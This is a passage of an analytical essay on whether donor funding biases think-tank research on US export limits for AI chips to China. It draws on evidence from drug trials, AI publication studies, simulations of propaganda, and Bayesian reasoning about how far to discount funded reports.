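CNAS and CSET therefore took positions that fit their philanthropic funding. If donors do influence opinions, CSET would be expected to side with Open Philanthropy, which gave it far more than Nvidia did. But the fit is weak evidence of influence, since many people reached the same view without such donors. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that Nvidia's chips would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. The Washington Post's *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* reports that he and Oren Cass, who runs a conservative think tank, also backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill on chip exports. Neither man is known for concern that AI will escape human control. R Street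 and AEI provide little evidence about donor influence, because R Street's position is what one would expect of a free-market group regardless of its funding, and AEI names no donors.

Nobody can predict CSIS's position by adding up its gifts from technology companies, because it is hard even to tell which policy those donors would prefer. Nvidia gives it between $50,000 and $99,999. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang courts Washington amid China chip export debate* (Combs, 2025) reports that CSIS hosted a discussion with Huang in December 2025, while Congress was debating limits on chip exports to China, and that he spent the same day trying to influence lawmakers. But Amazon, which gives CSIS at least $250,000, is a big investor in Anthropic and needs Nvidia's chips for its own data centres. Some large companies in the industry supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of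 Chinese ones. The CSIS event gave Huang a respectable platform, but he runs the company at the centre of the debate, and most think tanks would have been glad to host him.

As with the philanthropies, a better test would compare what institutions published before and after their funding changed. Nvidia said little publicly about politics before 2023, according to Fortune (2025), so there may soon be several such cases to examine.

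### The companies' charges against analysts

Nvidia has attacked its opponents' motives as well as their arguments. The New York Times reported that the company portrayed the limits, which Republicans had proposed, as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers". This is partly a complaint about perspective filtering, because it suggests that people who fear AI have filled the debate with others who share that fear. The complaint doesn't fit Pottinger or Cass, and an analyst who does fear AI may still be right about chips.

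Sleepy presents the most elaborate version of the charge, claiming that people around Anthropic were behind nearly every attempt to restrict Nvidia over five years. The personal links are real. Tarun Chhabra worked at CSET, then at the White House, and now runs national security policy at Anthropic. At a hearing in December 2025, he asked senators to keep chips like the H200 out of China. Two days later Senator Pete Ricketts, who had chaired the hearing, introduced a bill to freeze the existing limits for 30 months. Anthropic has also given $40 million to a non-profit whose affiliated political group spent more than $260,000 supporting Ricketts's re-election.

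These dates are evidence that Anthropic supports its allies, as most companies do, but not that it created them. A senator can't draft a bill and find a co-sponsor from the other party within two days of hearing one witness, so Ricketts had probably decided beforehand. Warren had worked on the GAIN AI Act before she met Amodei. Sleepy treats everyone who moved between CSET, the White House and Anthropic as a member of one faction. But government work on chip policy would attract people who already favoured limits, and Anthropic would want to hire them afterwards.

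In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, an academic who directs the Internet Governance Project, makes the more modest argument that China hawks and AI companies seeking protection from competition have encouraged Washington to impose the limits, and that the limits push Chinese firms towards domestic suppliers. His explanation doesn't require the two groups to conspire, because they want the same policy for different reasons.

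Huang's case has the same form as the antitrust argument. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, he said the nation is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, which in practice often means Nvidia's. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* objects that if Chinese chips are as good, Nvidia is missing no great market, and if they are worse, selling to China speeds up its AI. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Nvidia's chips could be better today while a ban leads China to make better ones in ten years, as Dalton also argues. Transformer depends mainly on Coefficient Giving for its funding, and Huang depends on Nvidia, but readers can check the argument without knowing about either interest.

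The analysts were more accurate about smuggling than Nvidia was. Fortune reported that after Anthropic called for stricter enforcement, Nvidia replied that American firms should not "tell tall tales" about electronics hidden in fake baby bumps or packed with live lobsters. In 2025, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concluded that large volumes of chips were probably reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026, Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

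His admission is stronger evidence than another report from a think tank that favours limits, because it went against his own interest. The other evidence comes from different kinds of data. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade, followed university purchases, shipments through South-East Asia and the owners of a $4.6 billion chip importer. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China.

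None of this settles whether the limits are wise. CNAS sees smuggling as a reason for better enforcement, but a critic could equally see it as proof that enforcement doesn't work. CNAS's donors may have influenced the remedy it proposed, but its factual claim is true regardless of who funds it.

Analysts may also soften their work because they fear a company that has never funded them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, described widespread fear among think-tank staff who publish work against Nvidia's interests, and rumours that the company had tried to get people fired (*Steven Adler reports that NVIDIA is attempting to stifle pro-export-control speach*). Adler says there is "no smoking gun of wrongdoing". He also heard that large AI companies disagree with Nvidia but keep quiet because they need its chips. These reports are second-hand, and fear did not stop analysts at CNAS from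 publishing, but people who believe the rumours may censor themselves even if the rumours are false.

### Influence without gifts

A company that controls the data researchers need can influence their work without funding it. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that technology differs from most other subjects of global importance because the industry that governments might regulate also produces and controls the data. Its scientists usually sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. A company can therefore withhold unfavourable results and publish favourable ones without falsifying anything. Most of the paper's examples come from social media, so they apply to security research on AI only by analogy.

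For example, Meta's studies of Facebook have used different standards of evidence. Researchers commonly treat a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Meta accepted a looser limit of 10% in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. In later studies of possible harms, Meta and outside academics used a stricter test that corrects for checking many outcomes at once. In one of them, people who left the platform before the 2020 election voted for Trump 2.6% less. Before the correction, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 1.5% of the time, which is below the usual 5% limit. The correction raised the figure to 7.6%, and the study reported no significant effect.

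The correction is good practice, and the academics had sound reasons to use it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to applying different standards to benefits and harms. An AI company that tests whether its model helps attackers break into a power grid makes similar choices about how many attempts to allow, how skilled the testers should be and what counts as help. If it tries several designs and publishes only one, outsiders can't tell what results the others produced.

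Companies also control access to what researchers study. Social media platforms gave researchers broad access to their data in the mid-2010s and later restricted it. AI developers decide who can examine a model before release, and for how long. An analyst who depends on such access is in much the same position as one who relies on a ministry's closed briefings. Wei and colleagues found in their interviews that university researchers often depend on companies for computing power as well.

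Companies can also steer attention towards someone else's part in a problem. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial distraction, and their examples include Coca-Cola's support for research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. Such research can be sound. In the security field, a company that sells targeting software might fund a study of errors in China's targeting software. The study could be useful even though it left the company's own product unexamined.

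The prospect of a job can have a similar effect. An analyst who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to be gentle about the company, and one who hopes to work at Nvidia has a reason to avoid the subject of smuggling. Chhabra's career isn't evidence of this, since he worked on these questions before Anthropic existed. But AI companies now hire from the small group of people who assess them, and disclosure policies cover the money analysts have received much better than the jobs they hope to get.

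For chip exports, the most valuable data would show where each chip went after its first sale. CNAS found that detailed information on smuggling is difficult to collect under existing law. Nvidia has developed a system, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect diverted chips. Huang has promised to share information with the government, though he made no such promise to researchers. If Nvidia offered its data to one friendly think tank, that think tank could honestly produce the most detailed reports in the field, while its critics would have to rely on customs records and leaks. CNAS proposes a legal duty to notify the government about AI chips. Officials would then no longer depend on what Nvidia chooses to tell them, but analysts outside government would need officials to share the data.

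## Comparing research by who paid for it

Analysts at CNAS and CSET have taken positions on chip exports that suit their philanthropic donors, but two think tanks are too few to show whether researchers' conclusions generally favor their funders. A better test would be to gather many studies of the same question by researchers with different funders, and have readers who don't know who paid record each study's conclusion. If 60% of the studies with one kind of funding supported a policy and only 40% of the others did, the gap would show how closely conclusions and funding are associated. Ideally, a lottery would also assign researchers to funders, so that the groups began with the same mix of opinions. Funders seldom award money by lottery, but medical researchers have made the simpler comparison on a large scale.

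### Drug trials

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that clinical trials suit this kind of comparison because most reports declare who paid and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. In 2017 Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Lundh and colleagues of 75 papers that had compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices.

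The table gives its main risk ratios, which show how many times as often something happened in industry-sponsored studies as in others. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| What the review compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
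| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67% of the industry-sponsored ones did. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be useful. The fourth row is based on only six papers, but it is the most relevant to think tanks because it compares what researchers found with what they said they had found. An analyst whose summary reports only the top of a wide range of estimates would create the same kind of mismatch.

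Industry-sponsored trials did as well as other trials on most of the usual checks, such as random assignment and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). Cochrane concluded that the standard checks don't detect whatever causes the difference in results. Careful methods in security research therefore may not show that funding had no effect.

The review says that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, a causal claim that a comparison of this kind cannot support. A company may pay mainly for trials of drugs it already expects to work. It may also test its drug against a weak alternative, which would be a real bias that checks on blinding would miss. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

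More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) found that 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. The gap can be larger in other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely as those without industry money to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

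Small samples can easily miss a difference. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of additives to infant formula and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. Yet 32 of the 40 industry trials were positive (80%), compared with 7 of the 11 with other declared funding (64%). With only 11 trials in one group, the comparison would usually miss a real gap of that size.

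### Why policy reports are harder to score

A drug trial has an outcome that its authors chose in advance, such as how many patients survived. But a report on chip limits may conclude that they slow China down, cost American firms too much and should continue in a different form. Researchers classifying the reports would have to decide whether that counts as support. They would also have to know which conclusion each funder prefers, which is difficult because many reports are paid for from general funds with dozens of donors.

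Energy researchers have tried to avoid the first problem by using software. Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, studied 26 university centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They scored 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources with VADER, a program that rates how positive a text sounds from the words in it. Centres that relied heavily on fossil fuel companies wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewables, and as positively about gas as the industry's own associations did. At centres less dependent on that money, solar and hydropower scored higher than gas.

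Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, defended Columbia University's energy centre, where Bordoff works. They pointed out that VADER gives a high positive score to the sentence "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." They also gave ChatGPT the 1,556 sentences about gas that the study had taken from the centre's reports. ChatGPT rated 24% of them positive, while VADER had rated 68% positive. Roughly a third of the 1,556 were scraps of tables, page headers and other fragments, and VADER had scored almost 80% of these as positive.

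These are serious faults, but Bordoff and Heal rescored only Columbia's sentences. If VADER overrates every centre's writing by about the same amount, the gap between centres could remain. Bordoff and Heal's other objections are harder to answer. Columbia's centre writes about pipelines and Russian exports, while many of the centres in the comparison study sustainability, so a difference in subject could look like a difference in opinion. The study also found no similarly favourable writing about oil, though most of the donors earn more from oil than from gas.

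Software of this kind would also do badly on chip exports. "Ending the limits would be a disaster" sounds negative but supports the limits. A newer language model would classify the sentence correctly, but the companies that build the best models have a stake in chip policy. A study of those companies' influence would therefore need human coders, at least to check the results.

### Topics and citations in AI research

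Nobody appears to have published a study that compares the conclusions of security research on AI by funder. Such comparisons are rare in most fields outside medicine. Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* reports that researchers reviewed about 14,000 articles on funding, bias and conflicts of interest and found only seven that discussed fossil fuels. The closest studies on AI cover technical research and count citations or topics.

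Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, sorted 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by the funders named in the acknowledgements. The 4,801 papers with industry money had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for the 25,190 with public or non-profit funding and 10 for the 19,820 with no funder named.

Citations measure attention, which a paper can earn by being good, by coming from a famous laboratory or by introducing widely used software. The study also overstates the link between funding and citations. It reports a correlation of 0.133 and concludes that the type of funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, or about 2%.

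Gnewuch and Ruas also looked at which fields the papers cite, a rough measure of the agenda effect. In papers with industry funding, 77% of citations went to the ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in those with none. The difference is small, and neither measure covers what the papers concluded.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, measured topics more directly. They compared 383 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with 795 from six American universities. They then searched a wider set of papers on generative AI for subjects they thought neglected. In that set, after the researchers divided credit for joint work, the universities published about 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but almost seven times as many on misinformation (53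 to eight).

However, the companies did not neglect every awkward subject. The universities had 28 papers on hallucinations and other factual errors and the companies had 24, so the subject took up a larger share of the companies' work. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so commercial interest could explain both this attention to factual errors and the shortage of work on misinformation. Strauss and colleagues also blame ideas about existential risk for drawing researchers away from everyday harms, but a count of papers can't separate that influence from commercial interest. The study also sorts papers by employer rather than by funder, and a university researcher may well have a company grant.

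*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 social media papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the 295 papers disclosed a tie anywhere in the text, which is fewer than half of those with ties. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work.

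That looks like an agenda effect, and it would suit a company that wants its users blamed. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the ties changed researchers' priorities or companies chose researchers whose priorities already suited them. They leave the question of whether findings on a given topic are biased to future work.

They also found that, for journal editors who had listed their funding on their CVs, public sources revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. Sorting security researchers by published donor lists will probably also put some funded people in the unfunded group. This usually makes a real gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

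### Press citations of think tanks on Ukraine

The closest statistical study of security think tanks concerns the war in Ukraine. The Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (2023) counted how often *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* mentioned 33 foreign policy think tanks in coverage of American military support for Ukraine. Between March 2022 and January 2023, think tanks with money from the Pentagon or its contractors received 1,064 of the 1,247 mentions, or 85%. Those without such money received 147, and the rest went to think tanks whose donors are unknown. Quincy concluded that the newspapers were more than seven times as likely to cite a think tank with defence money as one without it.

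Much of that ratio comes from the number of think tanks in each group. Quincy could identify the donors of 27 think tanks, and 21 of these had defence money. Those 21 averaged 51 mentions each, while the six without it averaged 25, so the ratio per think tank is about two. Even this ratio depends on Human Rights Watch, which documents war crimes and is not a typical think tank. It had 118 of the 147 mentions in the group without defence money, and the other five averaged six each.

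Think tanks with defence money therefore seem to get more attention, but size could explain a lot of it. A large think tank has more experts for a reporter to call and more donors of every kind. The count also doesn't distinguish small amounts of defence money from large ones. The Carnegie Endowment gets less than 1% of its funding from defence contractors, yet its 109 mentions are included in the 85%.

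Quincy also read samples of the think tanks' publications and statements to the press. Think tanks with substantial contractor funding often supported sending more weapons, while Carnegie mostly explained Russian politics. This evidence concerns conclusions, but Quincy quotes the samples without scoring them and doesn't mention hiding the funders from the people who read them. Human Rights Watch took no position on military aid, probably because of its mission. That mission also explains why it refuses arms makers' money, so its funding and its lack of a position may have the same cause.

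The Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint, acknowledges that its findings "do not necessarily establish causality". It says that determining whether money had changed any scholar's position was well beyond the study's scope.

### Selection and persuasion

Better scoring would not have solved that problem, because funders choose whom to support and often choose people who already agree with them.

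Suppose that 100 analysts study chip exports, 50 of them for limits and 50 against, and a philanthropy that favours limits hires 20. If it hires 16 supporters and four opponents, and nobody changes their mind, 80% of its analysts will support limits because of selection. If it hires ten of each and six opponents adopt the donor's view, the figure will also be 80%, but because of persuasion. Support among the 80 analysts it didn't hire would be 43% in the first case and 50% in the second. Comparing the two groups' reports would show a wide gap in both cases, and the gaps would be too similar to reveal whether selection or persuasion had produced them.

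Selection can also grow stronger over time. Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by industrial selection* uses the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry money can bias a whole scientific community without corrupting anyone in it, provided that researchers use different methods and the community rewards merit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues described the process in their earlier paper on technology research. A company funds scientists whose honest methods tend to favour its product, the money helps them publish, and their publications win them senior posts. Rewarding merit thus increases the bias, because the funded scientists really have produced more. A model can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens in security studies, where a think tank may promote people for reasons other than published research.

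Perspective filtering needs only selection, while a conclusion effect needs persuasion. Nuclear analysts and grant managers described both to Egeland and Pelopidas.

A think tank's opinions can also determine whose money it accepts. The Heritage Foundation used to take money from defence contractors but told Quincy that it had decided to refuse it. Its president has spoken publicly of confronting "well-connected defense contractors". Refusing the money may have made Heritage freer to criticise the contractors, but Heritage may equally have refused it because its leaders had already turned against high military spending.

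### A possible study of chip export limits

Researchers could run a useful version of the missing study on chip exports, where many institutions with different funders have addressed the same question. They would first collect every report since October 2022 on whether the United States should keep its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. They would need a fixed search, because choosing reports by hand would let them influence the result. To sort the reports by funder, they could start with Quincy's funding tracker and add data on money from philanthropies and technology companies. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout (2025) explain in *Big Ideas and Big Money* that the tracker also scores each think tank's transparency.

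Two coders would then read each report without its logo, authors' names or acknowledgements. They would record separately the report's estimate of how long the limits delay China, whether it recommends keeping them, and whether the summary matches the evidence in the body. An analyst can believe that the limits work and still oppose them, so a single score for "support" would confuse a finding with a preference. The coders will sometimes recognise a think tank's style anyway, so they would also guess who funded each report, to test how well the blinding had worked.

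The number of reports required depends on the size of the gap. Suppose that 60% of reports with AI-risk money support the limits and 40% of the others do. Researchers would normally use the 5% limit for statistical significance and want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. In the standard formula, those choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84. The number of reports in each group is then

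(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.1,

or 95 after rounding up. For a gap between 55% and 45%, each group would need about 390.

The formula assumes that reports are independent, but colleagues share editors, data and often opinions. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the required number of reports by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reports from each institution and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With ten reports from each institution and a ρ of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7. Each group would then need about 350 reports from 35 institutions, and there are probably not 35 institutions with AI-risk funding that have each written ten reports on chip exports. Detecting a gap between 70% and 30% would take only about 80 reports from eight institutions in each group, so the study could realistically detect a large difference but not a moderate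 one.

The researchers could distinguish persuasion from selection by following institutions whose funding changed. RAND, for example, received its first gift from Open Philanthropy for technology policy in April 2023, six months after the Biden administration introduced its main chip controls. Suppose that support for the controls in RAND's reports rose from 50% before the gift to 65% afterwards, while at similar institutions without new money it rose from 50% to 60%. Events that affected everyone, such as news about Chinese AI, would probably explain ten points of RAND's 15-point rise, and the gift might explain the other five.

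The researchers would then check who wrote the reports. If analysts who had worked at RAND before the gift became more favourable to the controls than their counterparts elsewhere, that would suggest persuasion. If their views stayed the same and the increase came from new staff, selection would be the better explanation. The researchers would also need to look at the years before the gift, since a donor may choose an institution because its views are already moving towards the donor's own. Heritage, for example, may have changed its position before its funding changed.

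A funder could make the test much stronger by giving researchers its records of applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. The two groups would have been very similar when they applied, so a later difference in their conclusions would more likely come from the money. Coefficient Giving and the Pentagon could both do this without publishing anyone's name.

However, coders can only score reports that exist. If no funder will pay for research on whether the limits make China more likely to attack Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made, the study might find no difference in conclusions even though funding had kept an important question from being studied. The researchers should also record which questions each report asks and compare them with a list drawn up by people who don't depend on grants.

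## How much to discount research because of its funding

A reader with one report and a list of its donors usually has no statistical comparison to consult, but still has to decide how far to believe the report. Probability theory shows which facts about the donors matter and how a given suspicion about a funder should change the reader's opinion, though it can't supply the missing facts.

### The evidence in one report

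Suppose an institute reports that some military use of AI is a serious threat. The report is good evidence if the institute would probably have written it had the threat been serious, and probably not otherwise. The likelihood ratio measures this:

P(report if the threat is serious) ÷ P(report if it is not).

An institute with no stake in the answer might raise the alarm about 90% of serious threats and 30% of minor ones. Its alarm is then three times as likely when a threat is serious as when it is minor (0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3), so a reader who sees the alarm multiplies their initial odds by 3. Someone who thought there was a 25% chance that the threat was serious (odds of 1 to 3) moves to even odds, or 50%.

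Now suppose the institute depends on a donor who worries about such threats, and that the institute would raise the alarm about 60% of minor ones. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the same reader ends up with a 33% probability that the threat is serious. The report is much weaker evidence than before, but it still has some value. It would be worthless only if the institute were equally likely to raise the alarm about serious and minor threats.

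The 60% figure could arise because analysts slant their findings to please the donor, or because the donor chose analysts who sincerely see threats everywhere. The calculation is the same in both cases, so a reader can discount a report without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

Suppose instead that the institute concludes that the threat is minor, and assume that it always publishes one conclusion or the other. An institute with no stake in the answer would reach this conclusion for 70% of minor threats and 10% of serious ones, a ratio of 7 to 1. The institute with the worried donor would reach it for 40% and 10%, a ratio of 4 to 1. Its finding that a threat is minor is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from an institute with no stake, but stronger evidence than its own finding that a threat is serious.

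A finding against the funder's interest is the best evidence only if the funding also makes the institute less likely to miss a real threat. Suppose an institute calls 40% of minor threats minor but, because its staff search so hard for danger, calls only 2% of serious threats minor. It is then 0.4 ÷ 0.02 = 20 times as likely to call a threat minor when it is minor as when it is serious. If it instead overlooks 10% of serious threats, the ratio falls to 4, and its reassurance deserves less credit.

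Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Suppose that half the drugs in each group deserved a favourable verdict. Even if every deserving drug got one, 90% of the undeserving drugs in the company group must have got one too, so the likelihood ratio of a favourable company report was at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. For a favourable non-profit report, the ratio could have been as high as 4.2.

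But companies may have sponsored research mainly on drugs they had reason to think were good. If 90% of their drugs deserved a favourable verdict, the ratio could have been as high as 2, and readers should have been more optimistic about those drugs to begin with. The right discount therefore depends on how the funder chooses what to fund, which can't be inferred from the percentages. The gap in this study is also much wider than the average Cochrane found across drug and device trials.

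Nobody has comparable figures for security research on AI, so a reader has to try a range. The reader who began at 25% should end up at 43% if the worried donor's institute would raise the alarm about 40% of minor threats, and at 30% if it would do so for 70% of them. That range is wide, but even at the low end the report should raise the reader's estimate.

The discount should also vary within a report, because some claims are easier to check than others. An analyst who counts chip shipments from public customs records has little room to please a donor, since a critic can repeat the count. Forecasting whether AI will make a crisis in 2035 harder to control leaves much more room, and nobody will be able to check the forecast for years.

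### Several institutes that agree

When a second institute agrees with the first, the reader should ask how likely it was to agree if the first was wrong. Goldman proves the point with likelihood ratios. The ratio for both reports together is the ratio for the first report multiplied by

P(second agrees if the first is right) ÷ P(second agrees if the first is wrong).

A guru's blind follower always agrees with the guru, so the extra factor is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true even of an institute that agrees with the first institute only 80% of the time, if it is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when it is right.

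The second institute can add evidence by collecting its own data or by checking the first institute's work critically. Suppose it agrees with the first institute 80% of the time when the first is right and 40% of the time when the first is wrong. Its agreement is then twice as likely if the first is right, so if the first report has a likelihood ratio of 3, the two agreeing reports together have a ratio of 6.

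For numerical forecasts, correlation does the same job. Suppose n institutes estimate how many months the chip limits will delay a rival. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and any two institutes' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their forecasts has a variance of σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. The average of m completely separate forecasts has a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives

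m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred would be worth 1.98, and no number of them could be worth more than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out limits of this kind for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several quantities). They considered that distribution a reasonable approximation in many practical cases.

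The simple formula needs the stronger assumptions that every institute is equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation between their errors. If errors are normally distributed, one analyst's typical error is twice another's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the less accurate analyst adds no information. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines how much one more correlated expert adds.

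The formula also holds only if the errors average out to zero. If a donor's outlook leads every institute to overestimate the delay by six months, the average of their forecasts will be six months too high however many institutes there are.

In an invented example, five institutes forecast the delay. Leaked data that all five use accounts for 30% of the variance in each institute's error, the outlook of their shared donor for 10%, and advice from the same former officials for another 10%. If these influences are unrelated to one another, their shares add up, and any two institutes' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

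| Situation | Correlation | Worth in separate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The five institutes as described | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Five more institutes of the same kind join them | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Each of the five has a different, unrelated donor | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| One equally accurate outsider with no shared sources joins | 0 with the others | 2.7 |
| Each of the five collects its own data | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Adding one outsider helps far more than adding five new members of the group. In this example, separate data also help more than separate donors, but only because the leaked data are assumed to be the largest shared influence. Changing donors might matter most if a donor had picked most of the analysts in a field for their outlook. CSET and RAND have shared a large donor, Open Philanthropy, and a leader, Jason Matheny, so an official who finds them in agreement should also ask how much data they shared.

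Readers can sometimes correct for shared data directly. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share some information. If two institutes have each examined 100 shipments, 60 of them the same, together they have examined 140, not 200. Readers can make this correction when the institutes publish their lists of shipments, but not when they cite unnamed officials, because both may have spoken to the same person.

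### Honest studies and a misleading record

Even readers who know which studies overlap can go wrong if someone else decides which studies reach them. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) examined this with a computer simulation of the tobacco industry's methods. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking and questioned the rest.

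In the simulation, scientists compare treatment A, which works half the time, with treatment B, which works slightly more often, though nobody knows that at the start. Each scientist begins with a random degree of belief in B, tries whichever treatment seems better a fixed number of times, and updates that belief using their own results and those of their contacts. Policymakers run no trials. They begin sceptical of B and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the results and sends the policymakers only those that favour A.

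The propagandist invents nothing, and the scientists are honest and competent. Yet under many settings the scientists correctly settled on B while the policymakers became nearly certain of A.

Some studies of B give misleading results by chance, and the propagandist can use them. If B works 55% of the time and each study consists of ten trials, B will succeed in fewer than half of the trials in about 26% of studies. Twenty scientists testing B would produce about five such studies in each round. With 100 trials per study the share falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. Policymakers were therefore harder to mislead when studies were large, when B was clearly better, and when they listened to more of the scientists. Adding scientists often made policymakers easier to mislead if they didn't also listen to more scientists, because the propagandist then had more misleading results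 to choose from.

In another version, the propagandist pays for new studies and publishes only those that favour A. With a fixed budget, the propagandist does best by funding as many tiny studies as possible. Weatherall and colleagues think that sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, because it costs less and nobody can dismiss the studies as the industry's own.

In industrial selection, which Holman and Bruner modelled in 2017, a funder supports scientists whose usual methods already favour its product. The money helps those scientists publish, run larger studies and train students who use the same methods.

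Holman and Bruner's main example concerns drugs meant to stop heart failure. Some researchers found that the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats. Others later measured deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. Industry had paid for the heartbeat studies but not the studies of deaths. Even if the scientists who measured heartbeats were entirely honest, the published research would still have encouraged doctors to prescribe a dangerous drug.

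Funded research can also have faultless methods and still serve the funder. The tobacco industry's committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work helped the industry by giving people another cause of lung cancer to talk about. Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* describes a similar case from nutrition. Harvard researchers said industry money had not affected their work, but funding people already convinced that fat causes heart disease still changes the evidence others see.

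Few experiments in security research can be repeated hundreds of times, so the simulation is only a loose guide to the field. War games are the closest equivalent. If ten universities each run a handful of games about AI in a nuclear crisis, some games will stay calm and some will end in war, partly by luck. A company selling military AI could circulate the results of the calm games, and a philanthropy that fears the technology could circulate those that ended in war. Each could sincerely believe it was publicizing the most important results.

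The simulated policymakers are also more gullible than real ones need to be. They treat each result from the propagandist as new evidence, even if a scientist has already told them about it. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist lost some influence. The simulated policymakers also never consider why one source sends only bad news about B. A legislative aide who receives five reports from the same company could consider this and search for the reports the company didn't send.

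Hearing both sides is a weaker remedy than it sounds. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reported one result favouring each treatment in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random. A committee that always invites one supporter and one opponent of chip limits may make lopsided evidence look balanced.

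### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, signs of interest or bias, and their past record. In *Expertise and public policy*, the Australian parliamentary library recommends that policymakers ask a very similar set of questions.

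A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts answering more of the objections as indirect evidence of greater expertise. He warns against giving much weight to speed and polish, which skilled debaters can learn. The warning applies well to think tanks, whose staff brief officials and journalists as part of their job.

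Credentials partly reflect agreement, because the people who award them look for mastery of methods and facts they accept. If the same philanthropy has paid for an analyst's fellowship, first job and favourable reviewers, a long CV may be less independent of the analyst's conclusions than it looks.

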